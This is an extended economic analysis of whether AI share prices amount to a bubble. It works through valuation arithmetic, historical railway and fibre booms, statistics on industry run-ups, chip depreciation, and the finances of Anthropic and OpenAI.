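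The same example shows how a price can collapse even when investors have acted sensibly. An investor who pays 33.3 is making a fair bet. The price will halve if the investor then learns that growth will be 2%, and rise by half if the news is that growth will be 6%.

Pástor and Veronesi used a fuller version of this model to calculate how much investor uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's prices at its peak, and found the amount high but plausible. Because they worked backwards from the prices, this shows only that the prices could have been rational. The unusual volatility of technology shares at the time gives some independent support, because great uncertainty should also make share prices volatile. Uncertainty affects prices most when shares offer little extra return over bonds, as they did in 2000 and, by Lamont's measure, do again now.

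The example keeps the required return at 8%, but a technology that spreads through the economy may change it. Pástor and Veronesi examine this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). While companies are trying out a new technology on a small scale, its failure would hurt only a few of them, and investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares. They therefore accept a fairly low return for the risk. If the technology proves productive, prices rise. But as the whole economy begins to adopt it, its setbacks affect everybody's income, and owning other shares gives less protection. Investors then demand a higher return, which lowers prices and can outweigh the good news about profits.

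The resulting rise and fall looks like a bubble on a chart. Investors could not have predicted it, because nobody knew at the start whether the technology would be good enough for general use. Historians see the pattern repeatedly because they study the technologies that succeeded. US data on railways from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005 support the model's predictions. If the model also describes AI, AI shares could fall even if Roubini is right about economic growth.

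The results of Greenwood and colleagues partly fit this theory. They found ordinary average returns and a higher risk of a crash, as one would expect if investors were making fair bets on an uncertain technology. The theory less easily explains why heavy share sales helped to identify the crashes, since fair prices should already reflect such public information. It also does not explain Lamont's survey evidence, because people who buy a share they believe is overpriced are not making the kind of estimate that Pástor and Veronesi describe.

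### What a $2 trillion company must earn

One way to judge a high price is to work backwards and ask what the company would have to earn to justify it. Take a company worth $2 trillion that pays no dividend, and suppose its investors require a return of 10% a year. After ten years it must be worth

$2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $5.19 trillion.

If investors will pay 25 times annual profit after ten years, the company must by then earn about $207 billion a year. At a 25% profit margin, it needs revenue of about $830 billion. The table shows how these figures change with the required return and the final price-earnings ratio. Each cell gives the annual profit needed after ten years, followed by the revenue at a 25% margin.

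| Required return | Value in ten years | At 15 times profit | At 25 times profit | At 35 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $4.32 trillion | $288bn; $1,151bn | $173bn; $691bn | $123bn; $493bn |
| 10% | $5.19 trillion | $346bn; $1,383bn | $207bn; $830bn | $148bn; $593bn |
| 12% | $6.21 trillion | $414bn; $1,656bn | $248bn; $994bn | $177bn; $710bn |

The hardest case requires more than three times as much revenue as the easiest. The final ratio makes the most difference and is also the hardest to know, because it depends on what investors in 2036 will expect of later years.

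A ratio of 25 is optimistic. Assuming the company pays out all its profit from then on and investors still require 10%, the formula for fundamental value gives 25 only if profit grows by 6% a year forever, which is roughly Roubini's 4% growth plus 2% inflation. If the economy instead grows at its old rate of 2%, with the same inflation, and the company's profit grows with it, the ratio should be about 17. The company would then need a profit of around $311 billion.

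The calculation also assumes that the company sells no new shares. If it increases the number of shares by 2% a year to pay for data centres, it must be worth $6.3 trillion after ten years for each share to return 10%. At 25 times profit and a 25% margin, that requires revenue of just over $1 trillion.

Such profits are achievable. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, multiplied by four, is $261 billion a year, already more than the $207 billion in the central case. A company with ordinary margins would find it harder to reach the revenue needed for such profits. Walmart and Amazon, which have the highest sales in the world, each took in roughly $700 billion in 2025. At Nvidia's margin of 56%, revenue of about $370 billion would be enough to earn $207 billion.

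Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed. On the central assumptions, it would need annual revenue of about $620 billion in ten years to justify that valuation. Francis puts its latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so its sales would have to grow by about 25% a year for a decade.

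To justify its $2.2 trillion valuation, SpaceX would need about $910 billion of yearly revenue by 2036, at a 25% margin. Elon Musk has promised investors $1 trillion of yearly revenue before the end of this decade, Landymore reports. An investor could doubt that promise and still think the price is fair, because the calculation requires slightly less revenue and allows more time to reach it. But the margin matters as much as the revenue, and at 10% the company would need about $2.3 trillion of yearly sales.

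### Whether profits themselves are inflated

The main objection to the earnings view is that the profits may be temporary. Share prices can look reasonable relative to profits if a spending boom has pushed profits too high. O’Mahony calls this an "earnings bubble", as opposed to a valuation bubble.

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips from a supplier with Nvidia's margin. The supplier reports $56 of profit at once. If the buyer spreads the cost over six years, it reports an expense of $17 in the first year. The two companies' combined profit rises by $39 that year, even if the chips never earn anything. In each of the next five years, it is $17 lower than without the purchase. As long as spending grows quickly, profits from new sales hide these later expenses. When spending levels off, the supplier's profit stops growing while the buyers' expenses continue to rise.

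An investor who owns the whole S&P 500 owns both companies, so the effect can make the index look cheaper than it is. Barclays' forecast that AI will supply three quarters of next year's profit growth is also less reassuring, because part of that growth is other companies' spending.

Baker goes further. He thinks most of Nvidia's chips went to companies it supported with investments, loans or guarantees, and that this support hugely increased its sales. Francis reports that Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion in July, more than its revenue for the quarter. That comparison exaggerates the support, because the stakes built up over more than one quarter and their value can include price gains as well as what Nvidia paid. But it also leaves out loans and guarantees.

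Stephen Roach, a former chief economist of Morgan Stanley, concludes that the planned build-out of data centres "won't happen". In *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026), he cites an estimate that it will cost $10 trillion by 2032, or 3.6% of GDP over seven years, compared with an average of 1.1% for canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecoms. If he is right, suppliers will not receive many of the orders that investors are counting on.

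Spending can exceed the historical average. Roach's figures imply an average GDP of about $40 trillion, and 1.1% of that is $440 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers are probably already spending more than this on AI. The comparison is a reason to doubt that spending can keep rising, but it does not show that spending is about to fall.

Defenders of current prices can reply that suppliers profit first in any building boom, including booms that pay off. A railway's suppliers, for example, earned their profits before it had carried many passengers. The gap between the supplier's profit and the buyer's costs is therefore weak evidence of whether the investment was a mistake. If users eventually pay enough for AI, the buyers' new revenue will more than cover their later costs.

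Those who defend current prices can also point out that most of the money has come from established businesses. AEI says the large companies have paid for most of their AI spending from free cash flow, the cash left over after running and investing in the business. This argument has weakened because, according to Roach, the combined cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is turning negative in 2026.

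Share prices suggest that investors have taken the objection seriously. At the close on 24 November, Nvidia was worth about $3.8 trillion, only 14 times its latest quarterly profit multiplied by four. For a company that pays out all its profit to investors who require a 10% annual return, that ratio implies profit growth of about 3% a year, far below Nvidia's recent rate. Investors may already expect its profit growth to slow sharply or its profits to fall for a time. The larger the fall, the less this protects them. If Nvidia's profit halved and did not recover, its shares at that price would cost 29 times earnings.

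## The case that the technology can succeed while its investors lose

The third view is that AI may bring large economic gains, but its builders may not capture enough of them to cover their spending, as Krugman wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that "some investors are likely to lose a lot of money", according to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

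On 12 November 2026 Krugman discussed the question with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, both former chairs of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Bernstein was the most confident of the three that AI is a bubble, though he called his case speculative. Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026) gives his figures. The industry has invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans about $6 trillion through 2030. Its revenue is just under $300 billion, and he estimates that it needs seven to ten times as much, $2 trillion to $3 trillion, to justify the spending. He has sold some of his technology holdings and owns no SpaceX shares.

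Furman takes no side on whether there is a bubble. He would not be at all surprised by one, but he does not trust his analysis enough to act on it. His main reason for suspecting a bubble is that customers can easily leave an AI company. He said that a user who complains to Claude about the cost will get instructions for moving to ChatGPT. He also thinks most people will soon be content with older models, just as most drivers have no use for a car that can go 1,000 miles an hour. He weighs these reasons against his mistaken call on Tesla and the small chance that one AI company becomes immensely valuable.

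Furman keeps his savings in a fund that aims to own every listed company in the world, and says this implies a bet that AI is not a bubble. His choice of fund is weak evidence of what he believes, because somebody with no opinion on AI would hold the same one.

Krugman said he was "surprisingly uncertain". He finds AI valuations hard to understand given the dot-com precedent, but people who know the technology better, such as the writer Azeem Azhar, have given him reasons to think they make sense. He also doesn't see the popular enthusiasm of earlier bubbles, when bars showed financial news instead of sport. Lamont's data on money moving into brokerage accounts suggest that small investors are more involved than Krugman thinks, but he is right that established companies are doing most of the building. He suggested, half-jokingly, that their billionaire founders want to repeat their early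 successes.

### How competition passes the gains to users

An investment cycle usually starts with high profits, which attract rivals who all build on the same forecast of demand. Because construction takes years, the new capacity does not affect prices until much of the money is spent. Then the rivals' projects are finished at about the same time and prices fall. The financial historian Edward Chancellor calls this the capital cycle, according to ipcc.ca (2025). It ends when poor returns discourage further building.

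Suppose a data centre supplies one unit of computing a year. It costs $2 a year to run, and its owner needs another $8 a year to recover the construction cost and earn a normal return. The price of a unit is $20 minus $1 for every centre in operation. With five centres the price is $15, so each owner receives $5 a year more than the $10 needed.

At ten centres the price would be $10, which just covers the full cost, so the market has room for five more. Three companies notice this, and each adds three centres. That is fewer than the market could absorb, but together they add nine. In the table, the users' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

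| Data centres | Price per unit | Owners' profit above a normal return | Users' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15 | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 10 | $10 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| 14 | $6 | −$56 | $98 | $42 |
| 16 | $4 | −$96 | $128 | $32 |

With 14 centres, the owners lose heavily, but no centre closes because the $6 price still exceeds the $2 running cost. The low price therefore lasts until demand grows or the centres wear out. Users gain so much that society is better off than before the building started, although it would have done better with ten centres. With 16 centres, the waste outweighs the extra benefit to users, and society is worse off than it was with five.

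*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the US kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while everybody else, mostly consumers, received the rest. In the earlier calculation, a $2 trillion company needed a profit of about $207 billion a year by 2036. If that profit were 3.7% of the value the company created, the total would be about $5.6 trillion a year.

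A company that keeps 3.7% of an enormous benefit can do very well if the innovation was cheap, so Nordhaus's figure does not show that innovators usually lose money. The figure is also an average, and some companies keep far more. Furman noted that Google won about 90% of the search market because nearly everybody wanted the best search engine. He sees no such effect in AI, where several models work well enough. If he is right, competition should push prices down, as in the example. The Irish Times raises the possibility that AI companies could still keep more of the gains by using their models to enter other businesses, such as drug discovery or driverless cars.

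### Perez's installation and deployment phases

Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, argues that a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. She counts five technological revolutions since the late 18th century: the first factories, steam and railways, steel and heavy engineering, mass production, and information technology, which began in the 1970s. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez’s deployment framework?* (2026) describes each as lasting 50 to 60 years.

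In the installation phase, speculators pay for new infrastructure, old industries suffer and share prices rise too far. A crash follows, and governments respond with new rules. In the deployment phase, businesses invest to produce and sell rather than to speculate, and the technology spreads through the economy. Perez considers AI part of the information technology revolution and still in its installation phase. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in 2025.

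Perez does not think a crash is enough to bring on a golden age. After earlier revolutions, governments created antitrust agencies to restrain powerful companies and welfare states to protect workers. Her next book will examine the roles of government, business and civil society, according to an interview by Lebdioui (2025).

The timing of her phases is hard to apply to AI. If the information technology revolution began in the 1970s and lasts 50 to 60 years, it should now be nearly over, and it already had its crash in 2000. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* considers whether AI is instead the start of a sixth revolution, in which case the installation phase has only just begun. Because the scheme fits either starting date, it gives investors little help in judging when a crash might come.

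The historian William Quinn disputes that a bubble is a good way to pay for infrastructure. He told Harford that Britain's railway bubble left it with a very inefficiently designed network, which still causes problems, while much of Europe relied on central planning. During the mania of the 1830s, the *Edinburgh Review* complained that two, three or four companies often proposed rival lines between the same places. Investors who buy because they fear missing out have little reason to ask which line the country needs. Quinn's example suggests that the same money could have bought something better, though Perez may be right that bubbles leave useful things behind.

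### British railways in the 1840s

In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko examines the Railway Mania, the British investment boom of the 1840s. He reports that Parliament approved 805 miles of new railway in 1844 and 4,538 miles in 1846. Investors typically paid a small deposit, such as £1 on a £20 share, and owed the rest when the company asked for it.

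Spending on Britain's railways peaked at about £44 million in 1847. *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) puts the country's GDP in those years at £460–600 million, so the spending equalled between 7% and 10% of national output. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* gives 7% and says this was half of all investment in the economy.

Odlyzko puts the total cost at 15% to 20% of a year's GDP in one paper, but his 2012 comparison with the US economy implies nearly 30%. The AI build-out would be of similar size, at about 25% of one year's GDP, based on the $10 trillion estimate that Roach cites.

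Railway shares peaked in mid-1845 and fell for about four years. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York & North Midland Railway fell 83%, from £120 to £20. Shares in the larger London and North Western fell by about 55%. Railways had cost more to build and run, and carried fewer people and goods, than their promoters had expected. Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the lack of traffic from reliable measures of demand available at the time.

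Construction spending peaked two years after share prices did, and in 1850 it was still higher than in any year before 1845. Companies had already spent so much on half-finished railway lines that completing them for a small return was better than abandoning them. A fall in AI shares might likewise take a year or two to slow data centre construction, at least where builders have already signed contracts and started work.

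By the early 1850s, companies had built about 4,000 of the roughly 8,000 miles of railway that Parliament approved during the mania, tripling the existing 2,000-mile network. Passengers and businesses gained what Odlyzko calls the world's best transport infrastructure. In 1847 the builders employed a workforce about twice the size of the British Army. The shareholders, however, were ruined. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

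In an earlier mania, in the 1830s, investors put about £70 million into railways. Share prices collapsed then too, but *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the lines turned out to be profitable. By 1843–44 investors who had held on were earning more than they would have from government bonds. This success helps to explain the disaster that followed, because investors in the 1840s remembered that the previous doubters had been wrong. Odlyzko told Harford that another mania in the 1860s was again a disaster for investors. Three railway booms in one country are a small sample, but they show that investors in a speculative boom do not always lose.

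### American fibre, 1996–2002

In the late 1990s, US telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country to carry internet traffic, financing some of it with loans from their equipment suppliers. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at around $100 billion, or about 1% of US GDP in 2000. The whole telecoms boom was larger, since this figure excludes local networks and mobile phones, but it was still far smaller than the Railway Mania relative to the economy.

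The companies relied on a forecast that was far too high. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest builders, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling roughly every year. Over three years, the faster rate would produce almost 2,000-fold growth, compared with eightfold at the slower one. Several companies planned for the faster rate, while better equipment allowed each fibre to carry much more data.

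WorldCom's shares fell from more than $60 in 1999 to less than $1 before it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. Shares in the electronic equipment industry, which includes makers of chips and telephone equipment, fell by as much as 75% in the two years after 1999, according to Greenwood and colleagues. The Nasdaq index did not pass its March 2000 peak until 2015.

The cables remained in the ground. Creative Strategies, an industry analysis firm, says that fibre that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was fully used by 2010. This is plausible, since traffic that grows by only 50% a year is 38 times larger after nine years. Households gained cheap internet access, and later companies, such as video streaming services, could use networks that earlier investors had paid for.

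### How AI differs from railways and fibre

The most important difference is that chips age much faster than track or cable. Fibre could lie unused for nine years and still be valuable. Google writes off its chips over six years, so if demand for AI arrived nine years late, the chips it bought in 2026 would already have been written off. Users would still have the buildings, the power connections and whatever researchers had learned about building models. An AI bust could therefore leave less behind than the earlier ones did.

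Short-lived chips also have an advantage for investors. In the data centre example, the price stays low for as long as the surplus capacity lasts. If much of that capacity wears out in six years and the owners do not replace it, prices can recover sooner than they did for railways. The owners would still have lost most of the money they spent on the original chips.

Relative to forecasts, AI also has more paying customers than long-distance fibre had, and some of its largest builders have other profitable businesses. Alphabet could lose a great deal on data centres without going bankrupt, which was not true of WorldCom. Companies that have borrowed heavily are more exposed. Brian Judge points out on interest.co.nz that AI revenue is uncertain while repayment dates are fixed, so even a busy data centre may not earn enough to pay its lenders.

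Odlyzko himself doubts that railways are a good guide to AI. He told Harford that people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. His objection makes the outcome more uncertain, because people who do not know what a technology will be used for can underestimate demand as well as overestimate it.

### What happened after earlier run-ups in share prices

The two precedents were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often investors lose. Greenwood and colleagues instead divided US companies into 48 industries, left out any with fewer than ten companies, and counted every case in which an industry's stocks had doubled over two years. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within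 two years. For an industry chosen at random, the chance of such a fall was 14%.

Several of the industries that crashed had products that changed everyday life. Shares in car makers, electrical equipment companies and utilities all fell by more than half after run-ups in 1928 and 1929. Software shares fell by 60% after 1999, but they had gained a further 128% in the two years after a run-up in 1978 and 42% in the two years after another in 1992. The success of a technology is therefore a poor guide to whether its shares are a good purchase at a particular time.

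Average returns were hard to predict because large losses and large gains cancelled out. Over the following two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%. The overall average was about zero, as was the return of the market as a whole. Returns were worse after run-ups of 150% or more, but there were only 15 of those, too few to rule out chance.

The crashes were also hard to time. In nine of the 21, the fall began within three months, and investors lost 41% on average in the first year. In the other twelve, they gained 22% in the first year, then lost the whole gain and more in the second. Greenwood and colleagues concluded that it was virtually impossible to beat the market over one year by selling after a run-up. Over two years or more, an investor could do better by also considering other features of the run-up. The table compares some of these features,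 measured when the run-up first met the test.

| Feature | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had listed, or issued at least 5% more shares, in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Change in volatility over a year, as a rank among all shares | up 9 points | down 3 points |
| Part of the two-year gain that came in the second year | 123 points | 90 points |
| Extra return on younger companies | 5 points | −2 points |
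| CAPE of the whole US market | 25 | 19 |
| Share turnover, as a rank among all shares | 67 | 70 |

Neither heavy trading, which many people associate with bubbles, nor sales growth helped to distinguish the industries that crashed from those that did not. Sales growth was high in both groups. This weakens one defence of AI shares, which is that Nvidia's revenue has doubled, because industries often had that kind of growth before a crash. The comparison does not refute the defence, because it did not test whether the companies' profits were large enough to justify their share prices.

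With eleven features and only 40 cases, some features would look useful by chance. After a strict correction for this, only the speed of the recent price rise remained a reliable sign in the US data. Six of the eleven, including share sales, rising volatility and the market's CAPE, passed a looser test that accepts some false positives.

The signs are mixed for AI shares. The CAPE of 40 that Lamont reported in January is far above the average in either group. But many of the biggest gains have gone to long-established companies such as Nvidia and Micron, while crashes tended to follow run-ups in which younger companies did best. Greenwood and colleagues also tested a slightly different version of Lamont's favourite sign, share issuance. They counted how many companies in an industry were selling shares, so SpaceX would count once however large its listing, and a company that increased its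 shares by 2% would not count.

Applying the odds to AI requires deciding which companies make up the industry. The study's classification would divide AI companies among several industries, as it did the dot-com companies. If the shares of one of those industries had doubled relative to the market in two years, the historical record would suggest roughly even odds of a crash. That figure does not measure the risk for a single company. Nvidia's shares fell 48% between 6 October and 20 November, which would have counted as a crash if a whole industry had fallen that far. An index of hyperscaler shares had fallen 27% from its peak when Krugman wrote on 8 November, which was too small a fall to count as a crash.

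### Whether the losses would stop with investors

A fall in AI shares could also hurt people who never owned any. Furman estimated that the boom adds six or seven tenths of a percentage point to US growth, Raw Story reports. He thinks that about 75% of data centre investment goes on imports, so Krugman expects much of the direct effect of a cut in that investment to fall on Taiwan and South Korea. The three economists agreed that the main danger for the US is that shareholders would feel poorer and spend less.

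Commentators differ on how serious the bursting of an AI bubble would be. Furman points out that falls in the stock market rarely cause recessions by themselves. Bernstein worries that hidden borrowing and circular financing could make a fall worse. Quinn takes some comfort from the 1840s, when banks had largely stayed out of the bubble and its collapse did limited damage elsewhere. Krugman, the most pessimistic, thinks a crash would almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than after the dot-com boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years.

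The government's response would affect how long a recession lasted. Krugman expects no response if the bust comes within two years, because the White House and Congress would fail to agree on one. Furman is less sure, since Donald Trump acted aggressively during the Covid pandemic and might want to sign stimulus cheques again. Bernstein noted that the budget deficit already exceeds 6% of GDP.

Furman's greatest fear is that companies, which usually rehire after a recession, may not need to if AI can do the work of the people they have laid off.

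## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Bernstein thinks AI revenue must grow seven- to tenfold to justify the spending. The revenue needed depends mainly on how long the chips last, what return investors want and how much more the companies build.

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion, of which $600 billion goes on chips that last five years and $400 billion on buildings that last 20. Depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, is then

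600 / 5 + 400 / 20 = $140 billion a year.

Investors who want a 10% return need another $100 billion. Electricity, staff and repairs might cost $60 billion, a quarter of depreciation and the investors' return combined, as in the earlier data centre example. The owners therefore need revenue of about $300 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, depreciation rises to $220 billion and the revenue needed to $380 billion.

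| Chip life | Yearly depreciation | Revenue needed, simple method | Revenue needed, as a level yearly sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $220bn | $380bn | $348bn |
| 5 years | $140bn | $300bn | $265bn |
| 6 years | $120bn | $280bn | $245bn |
| 8 years | $95bn | $255bn | $219bn |

The simple method slightly overstates the revenue needed because it includes a 10% return on the full $1 trillion every year, although the owners get part of their money back each year and need no further return on that part. The last column corrects for this by giving the constant yearly revenue that would repay the full amount with a 10% return. But rents usually fall as chips age, so the owners would need more than this in the early years and could accept less later.

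Real spending resembles the example. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet told investors that it spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Using Alphabet's six-year life for servers and a 20-year life for buildings, each $1 trillion of spending would need revenue of $286 billion a year.

### Past and planned spending

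The four largest hyperscalers will have spent about $1.4 trillion between 2024 and 2026. If three quarters of that is for AI, they would need about $315 billion of revenue a year to justify roughly $1.05 trillion of AI spending. Bernstein estimates the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion. On this comparison, customers already pay almost enough to justify what the companies have built so far.

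The comparison is too favourable in one respect, because the $315 billion is what data centre owners must receive, while many users pay an AI company that keeps part of the money for its own costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. If all users paid through companies like this, they would have to spend about $650 billion a year for data centre owners to receive $315 billion. An industry total may also count the same dollar twice, once when a user pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Google.

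The comparison is too harsh in other respects. Some of the data centres the companies paid for in 2026 are unfinished, so they could not have earned anything yet. Meta uses much of its computing power to choose advertisements and posts, and the gains appear as advertising revenue.

According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, Azeem Azhar estimated that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against the $21 billion of depreciation that the industry recorded. That left $4 billion for running costs and investors. In the example with five-year chips, revenue has to be 2.1 times depreciation, or $45 billion, so the data centres earned a little over half of what they needed. If the chips last only three years, depreciation should have been about $33 billion, and the owners were losing money even before paying for electricity.

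Revenue has grown quickly since that quarter, but so has the number of data centres. The $6 trillion that Bernstein says the industry plans to invest through 2030 would require about $1.8 trillion of revenue a year, or $2.3 trillion if chips last three years. Revenue would also have to cover AI companies' own costs, so his range of $2 trillion to $3 trillion is reasonable if the industry carries out its plans.

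Revenue must grow by 57% a year to go from $300 billion to $1.8 trillion in four years, and by 78% a year to reach $3 trillion. Amazon's management believes that its cloud business, which also sells ordinary computing, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That rate would still be too slow if the whole industry matched it. However, companies could cancel some of the planned construction if they saw revenue falling short.

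### Earlier estimates of the gap

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made the best-known early estimate in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started with the $150 billion a year that he expected Nvidia to sell to data centres, doubled it to allow for buildings and electricity, and doubled it again so that the businesses using the computing power could earn a 50% gross margin. That gave $600 billion in required revenue. On generous assumptions, he estimated the industry's revenue at about $100 billion, which left a gap of $500 billion.

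Since then revenue has roughly tripled from the level Cahn assumed, but chip sales have grown almost as fast. By Xinhua's figures, Nvidia's data centre sales now run at about $430 billion a year, so his formula requires $1.7 trillion in annual revenue. The gap has grown to $1.4 trillion, and revenue covers about a sixth of the requirement, as it did in 2024. The formula is harsh during a rapid build-out because it requires one year's revenue to repay one year's chip purchases, although the chips will generate revenue for several years.

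The consultancy Bain estimated in its 2025 technology report that by 2030 the industry would need to invest $500 billion a year, and would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to sustain that investment. Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short, even if businesses moved all their computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. The revenue forecast can't be checked until 2030, but the spending forecast was much too low, since four companies alone are probably already investing more than $500 billion a year in AI.

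### How long chips stay useful

Accountants must choose a chip's useful life before anyone knows how long it will last. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. It adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its cost is spread over four years, and $5,000 a year if spread over eight. The longer life raises reported profit, although the company has paid the same cash.

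Hyperscalers generally depreciate their hardware over five or six years. They used to assume shorter lives. Amazon extended the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some AI hardware from six years to five because technology was developing faster.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, thinks two or three years would be a realistic period over which to depreciate AI chips. According to Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, he has called the longer schedules "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His main reason is that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months. Princeton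 CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* adds that heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the older H100.

A chip can still make money after a faster rival appears. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does five times the work of an old one. Nobody should pay more than $1.20 an hour for the old chip, but if its electricity and cooling cost 40 cents an hour, the owner still earns 80 cents by running it. The old chip stops being worth running once the new chip's rent falls to $2 an hour. Long before then, it may be earning far less than its owner expected when buying it.

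In late 2025, critics could cite chip rents in support of their view. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that strong demand for used chips would show up in rental prices, and found little sign of it. Rents then rose in 2026. On 7 September, an H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost $3.28 an hour to rent, 22% more than a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that for the even older A100, the share of listed chips being rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September, and rents rose 20%, even though suppliers offered 13% more of them.

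These prices are approximate. In mid-October the H100's rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But a chip that nobody wanted after three years would not rent for either price after four, so the evidence counts heavily against Burry's estimates of how long the chips now in use will stay useful.

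A shortage makes it harder to say what the rents imply for newer chips. In September a B200, from the same generation as the GB200, rented for $6.75 an hour. If a B200 does four or five times the work of an H100, and customers could have rented as many B200s as they wanted, the H100 should have rented for about $1.35 to $1.70. The B200's advantage is smaller for some tasks, but a large part of the H100's rent probably reflects the shortage of better chips. Nvidia expects supply to remain tight until at least early 2028. Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for old chips.

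Ornn's estimates of long-term rents suggest that both sides may be partly right. A five-year contract for a B200 costs 54% as much per hour as a one-month contract, and a three-year contract costs 69% as much. These prices imply that the chip will rent for only 31% of today's one-month price in its fourth and fifth years. That is still a useful income, so the chip would remain useful for longer than Burry's limit. But 77% of its five-year rent would arrive in the first three years, when a five-year schedule with equal yearly charges would have recorded only 60% of its cost, so profits would look too high at first and too low later. These long-term prices are analysts' estimates, and customers may not be able to rent at them.

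The choice of depreciation schedule doesn't change how much cash a chip earns. Burry could therefore be right or wrong about the accounts whether or not the investment pays off. Rajgopal argues that an old chip that still works proves neither that the company spread its cost correctly nor that the chip earned more than the money tied up in it.

### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it listed its shares. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Customers that had been paying for a year were spending about nine times as much as before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and Tully puts the number a year earlier at 950.

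Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing power under its long-term contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

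The high price of short-term computing hurts Anthropic but helps data centre owners. A shortage can therefore make an AI company look weaker when spending on chips is earning its best return. When the shortage ends, the advantage should move back to the AI companies.

Anthropic's net losses make its operations look much worse than they are. It lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because it had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The business itself took in $6.6 billion more cash than it used over nine months, according to Sacra.

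Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion a year, compared with sales that were running at $80 billion a year in October. But the payments may well be larger in the early years. Tully also found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of the $630 billion of contracts listed in its first filing, so it would owe that money whatever its revenue turned out to be.

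### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its figures come from press reports and are less complete. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

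| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6bn | $13.1bn |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating result, third quarter | −$0.6bn | −$13.5bn |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | about +$2.5bn | −$10.9bn |
| Latest annualised revenue | $80bn (October) | about $50bn (end of November) |

The two companies' adjusted results exclude some costs, and may not exclude the same ones. Anthropic excludes shares paid to employees as well as the charitable charges. Paying employees in shares is a cost to existing owners even though the company spends no cash, so Anthropic's unadjusted loss is the better guide to whether it yet earns a profit for them.

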